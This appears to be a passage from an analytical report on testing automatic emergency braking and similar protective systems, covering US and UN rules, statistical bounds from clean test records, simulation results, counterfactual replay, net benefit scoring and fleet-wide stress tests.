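NHTSA kept the requirement, partly because IIHS reported that some cars already avoided every collision at up to 70 km/h, the highest speed it had tested. The carmakers' concern is reasonable, even though they had an obvious interest in an easier test. A standard with many dangerous scenes and only two harmless ones encourages carmakers to lower the threshold for braking. They could pass both sets of tests with better sensors, but lowering the threshold is cheaper.

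False braking also matters more under this standard because most drivers won't be able to turn AEB off. NHTSA decided that an off switch would significantly compromise the system's lifesaving benefits, and it made exceptions mainly for police vehicles and for uses such as towing. This prevents the harm that follows when drivers disable AEB, but it also means that most owners whose cars repeatedly brake for no reason can't switch the system off as a last resort.

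### A deadline that may move to 2031

Carmakers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, or 2032 for small manufacturers, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the change is not final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB still had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light.

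*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils" road users. Nearly all new light vehicles sold in the US already have automatic emergency braking under a voluntary commitment, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), so the dispute is about how well it must perform.

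*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. A lawsuit against the standard by the carmakers' trade association has been on hold since February 2025. NHTSA is now asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which is welcome, but it would have been better to have those data before choosing the tests.

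### The United Nations rule

UN Regulation No. 152 governs automatic emergency braking in cars in many other countries. Its text, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, states that approval tests cannot cover all traffic conditions and that false braking should not happen to the extent that it would "encourage the driver to switch the system off".

This is a sensible criterion, and carmakers could measure it by recording how often drivers turn AEB off and whether they do so shortly after a false activation. But it sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator would struggle to enforce it.

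According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan pointed out that the regulation's false-reaction tests came from rules for heavy vehicles on highways and that nobody had checked whether they suited cars in towns. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) later revised how testers assess false reactions.

France raised the problem of unwanted automatic braking again in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the French representative cited a fatal crash in Paris, press coverage of false activations and hundreds of reports to the French market surveillance authority. The international carmakers' association replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator, and that the car in the Paris crash had been doing 140 km/h in a city. The crash is therefore weak evidence about ordinary driving. The reports are harder to dismiss, but we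 can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many cars were on the road and how far they drove.

### What a clean test record can show

If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

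Thirty trials without a false activation therefore leave open a rate as high as about 10%, and 3,000 leave open a rate as high as about 0.1%. Running a car through the two American false-activation scenes, once with the driver braking and once without, gives only four trials. The approximation is inaccurate for so few, and the exact upper bound is 53% if the car passes all four. A car that braked for one steel plate in every 1,000 would pass both runs over the plate 99.8% of the time.

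Repeating the runs helps less than the formula suggests because they are not independent. Three hundred clean passes over the same plate in the same light mainly show that the car does not brake for that plate. Driving once over each of 300 plates on different roads would be far more informative.

The rule also explains why Vaicenavicius and colleagues test parts of the problem separately. Showing directly that a car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km would take about 300,000 km without a collision. The separate tests are about 3,000 approaches without a miss, to show that the car misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, and a survey of how often obstacles appear.

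Tests of real hazards have the same weakness. NHTSA was encouraged by a car that passed the hardest lead-vehicle test in two of five runs and passed all the others. This shows that a car can pass the hardest test, which was the legal question, but five runs are too few to measure its reliability well. The 95% interval for the car's success rate on that test runs from 5% to 85%.

### Counts from the road

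Field data cover far more driving than test tracks do, but they rarely separate justified actions from needless ones. For example, we cannot calculate a false-positive rate from NHTSA's total of 7,632 hard-braking events for Cruise without knowing how many of those events were needless and how many situations posed no danger.

Reviewing a random sample would largely fix this. Suppose reviewers watched recordings of 200 of those events, chosen at random, and judged 60 of them needless. The estimated share of needless stops would be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%, which implies a total of roughly 1,800 to 2,800. Dividing that total by the miles driven would give a rate that other companies could compare with their own.

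Without such a review, even a fall in hard braking is ambiguous. When NHTSA closed the case, it cited data showing less hard braking after Cruise's software updates. The updates may well have removed needless stops, but a car that reacted more slowly to real hazards would also brake hard less often, so regulators should look at near misses as well.

Complaints are a poor measure of phantom braking because they rise with publicity, as they did for Tesla. The car's own logs avoid this problem, but a car that brakes for a shadow may log the shadow as a pedestrian, so reviewers need the video too.

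The 3/*n* rule is especially easy to misuse with field data. The earlier bound for Tesla, one crash per 8,600 incidents, holds only if the incidents are a fair sample and NHTSA would have heard of any crash. If NHTSA would have heard of only a share *r* of crashes, the bound becomes 3/(*nr*). If *r* is one in ten, the bound is one crash per 860 incidents.

Repeated incidents in the same car may also be nearly identical, with the same driver on the same road. If the 3,547 vehicles that NHTSA listed account for all the incidents and each vehicle counts as a single trial, the bound is about one in 1,200, even with perfect reporting. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has checked, although these bounds are upper limits and not estimates of how often crashes happened.

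### A simulated emergency brake

Simulation avoids many of these problems because researchers can stage any number of harmless encounters and know exactly what happened in each, though they still have to stage enough of them. The November 2026 study *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* ran 200,000 trials in which a slow car followed a vehicle that braked to a stop, and 200,000 in which a pedestrian-sized object crossed the car's path. The last-resort brake received slightly inaccurate positions and speeds and made a decision ten times a second.

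| | Following a braking vehicle | Crossing traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable collisions | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable collisions with a brake command | 140,217 (99.95%) | 26,276 (75.8%) |
| Avoidable collisions missed | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Harmless trials | 18 | 71,497 |
| Needless brake commands | 4 (22%) | 799 (1.12%) |
| 95% interval for the false-positive rate | 6% to 48% | 1.04% to 1.20% |

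The 75 misses are few, and all were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, so most would probably have done little harm. But the false-positive rate in the same column comes from only 18 harmless trials, which the researchers call a small sample.

The interval for 4 out of 18 contains the true rates that are compatible with the result. If the true rate were 6.4%, the chance of four or more false positives in 18 trials would be only 2.5%. If it were 47.6%, the chance of four or fewer would be only 2.5%. So the brake might act needlessly in anywhere from about one in 16 harmless cases to nearly half of them.

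There were so few harmless trials because the vehicle in front always braked and the simulated car never slowed down on its own. Without intervention, almost every trial would have ended in a collision, so a device that braked every time would have been right in 99.99% of trials, the same precision the study reports for its brake. The researchers could add trials in which the vehicle ahead slows briefly and then speeds up again. With about 38,000 harmless trials, they could measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point.

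The crossing trials give a much firmer false-positive rate, but their success rate is harder to interpret because it counts brake commands rather than prevented collisions. On average, a command came 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the object. The simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to begin working, and a car loses only about 1 mph in the remaining 0.15 seconds. Some commands came early enough to help, especially at low speed, but many may have made little difference. The number of collisions prevented, and the impact speed in the rest, would be more useful measures.

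### Replaying events without the action

The study's best feature is that it ran each trial more than once, with different braking. In one run the car never braked, which showed whether the situation was dangerous. In another it braked at the earliest moment it could have detected the hazard, which showed whether a collision was avoidable. Comparing the monitor's run with these two is a form of counterfactual replay, in which researchers rerun the same events with and without the protective action.

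The same method works on recorded driving:

1. Reconstruct the positions and speeds of everyone nearby from the car's sensors.
2. Rerun the event without the action and note any collision.
3. Rerun it with the action, including the traffic behind.
4. Count the collisions that occur only in the first version as averted and those that occur only in the second as induced.

Suppose a carmaker replays 1,000 emergency stops with and without braking. The car hits something ahead in 20 of them without braking and in two with it. With braking, the car is also hit from behind in six, but one of those collisions happens without braking too. The system has therefore averted 18 collisions and caused five. The carmaker can then compare the severity of the averted collisions with that of the ones it caused.

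The third step is easy to leave out. The monitor study reports that no intervention caused a collision, but it simulated only one other road user at a time, either ahead of the car or crossing its path, so nobody could hit the car from behind.

When researchers do include a follower, the result depends heavily on the reaction time they assume. If the robotaxi in the earlier example makes an emergency stop from 20 mph, this time with a rider 12 metres behind, the rider stays clear with a reaction time of one second but hits the robotaxi with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A company could therefore bring its estimate of induced harm close to zero by assuming alert riders. Researchers should try a range of reaction times and check that the model reproduces real rear-end crashes.

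Replay also misses slower effects, such as drivers disabling a system they distrust. A randomised comparison can capture those. The MADIT-RIT trial did so by comparing deaths among patients whose defibrillators had different settings. A carmaker could send two AEB settings to randomly chosen halves of its fleet and compare crashes of every kind. Crashes are rare, so the comparison would need a great many cars, but large carmakers have enough.

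### Combining the errors in one score

Once an evaluation has counted averted dangers and needless actions, someone has to weigh them against each other. In 2006 the medical researchers Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a score called net benefit for tests that help doctors decide whom to treat. For a protective machine it can be written as

net benefit = (justified actions − *w* × needless actions) / all decisions,

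where *w* is the harm of one needless action divided by the harm that one justified action averts. This is *F*/*B* in the earlier threshold rule. A machine that never acts scores zero, so a negative score means that people would be better off without it.

The table gives the score for the crossing trials as a net benefit, in prevented collisions per 100,000 crossings. It generously counts each justified brake command as a prevented collision.

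| Crossings that would end in an avoidable collision | Needless stop does 1/50 as much harm | Needless stop does 1/10 as much harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +736 | +647 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +53 | −36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −15 | −104 |

With the same error rates, the brake goes from clearly useful to harmful as danger becomes rarer. With the lower weight, its benefits equal its harms when about one crossing in 3,400 would end in a collision. In the simulation, the rate was about one in three, excluding unavoidable collisions, so the trials alone are not enough to determine whether the brake would do more good than harm on a real street. As a backup, it would also encounter fewer real dangers than a main system does.

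People will disagree about *w*, so Vickers and Elkin plotted the score over a range of values. If one design scores higher than another throughout the plausible range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the lines cross, as they would for a cautious and a sensitive brake, the choice depends on how bad a needless stop is, and more crash testing won't settle that. The score also doesn't account for who is harmed. A system that protects pedestrians may stop needlessly and injure a motorcyclist, who gains nothing from that protection.

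### Testing recovery from a wrong belief

Any machine that relies on sensors will sometimes be wrong, so its recovery time is worth testing. Testers can deliberately give the software false information, then supply correct information and record what the machine does until it recovers. For phantom braking, they might simulate an obstacle that fades after half a second and measure how much speed the car loses before it releases the brakes.

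Testers could check whether a car stays still after a crash by staging an impact with a dummy and then deleting the dummy from the car's list of tracked objects. Cruise's car would presumably have failed this test. A school could issue a practice alert, cancel it and count how many people still act on the alert.

The tests must also include real dangers that look like false alarms at first. Otherwise designers could score well by making the software dismiss every surprising reading, which would shorten phantom braking but also make the car brake later for a real pedestrian.

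NHTSA's November proposal would add procedures to verify that AEB can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. Those checks are useful, but they would not cover cases where the system is wrong about its surroundings while all its parts are working.

### Stress tests for a whole fleet

Rates per car or per mile can hide failures that affect many cars at once. For example, two fleets of 1,000 robotaxis could both average one stuck car per evening. In the first, each car has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any evening. In the second, no cars get stuck on 999 evenings out of 1,000, and all of them do on the other evening. Only the second fleet can bring a city's traffic to a standstill, as nearly happened in parts of San Francisco during the blackout and parts of Wuhan during the outage.

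A clean record is also much weaker evidence against a shared failure. After 100 uneventful evenings, the second operator has only 100 trials, because a shared failure would affect all the cars on the same evening. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3% per evening. Treating the 100,000 car-evenings as separate trials would wrongly give a bound of 3 in 100,000.

Operators should therefore create the shared failure deliberately. They can do much of this in simulation, by switching off every traffic light or cutting every car's data connection. Simulations may be wrong about how quickly remote staff work, so it also helps to have parked cars send many realistic requests to the real staff. This doesn't disrupt any journeys as long as other staff are serving the cars on the road. Gradually increasing the number of requests would show how many it takes for the queue to start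 growing.

The results should include the largest number of cars stopped in live lanes at once, the longest wait and the time needed to clear the roads. A tester posing as a fire dispatcher should call the emergency line during the busiest part of the exercise, because staff who answer promptly on a quiet afternoon may not do so during a blackout.

### Measures for each protective action

| Protective action | Good done | Needless actions | Induced harm | Exposure |
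|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Collisions prevented and impact speeds reduced, from replays | Needless stops by severity, from a random sample of recordings | Rear-end crashes and occupant injuries that replays without braking avoid | Miles, by type of road |
| Stopping in traffic | Crashes avoided by not driving on | Stops in a live lane with a safer place within reach | Crashes with the stopped car, and minutes lost by emergency vehicles | Miles, plus the most cars stopped at once |
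| Moving after a crash | Second collisions avoided by clearing the lane | Moves to a place no safer than the first | People hit or dragged after the first impact | Collisions, real and staged |
| Sounding an alarm | Patients who received help sooner | Non-actionable alarms | Delayed help for other patients, and lost sleep | Patient-days |
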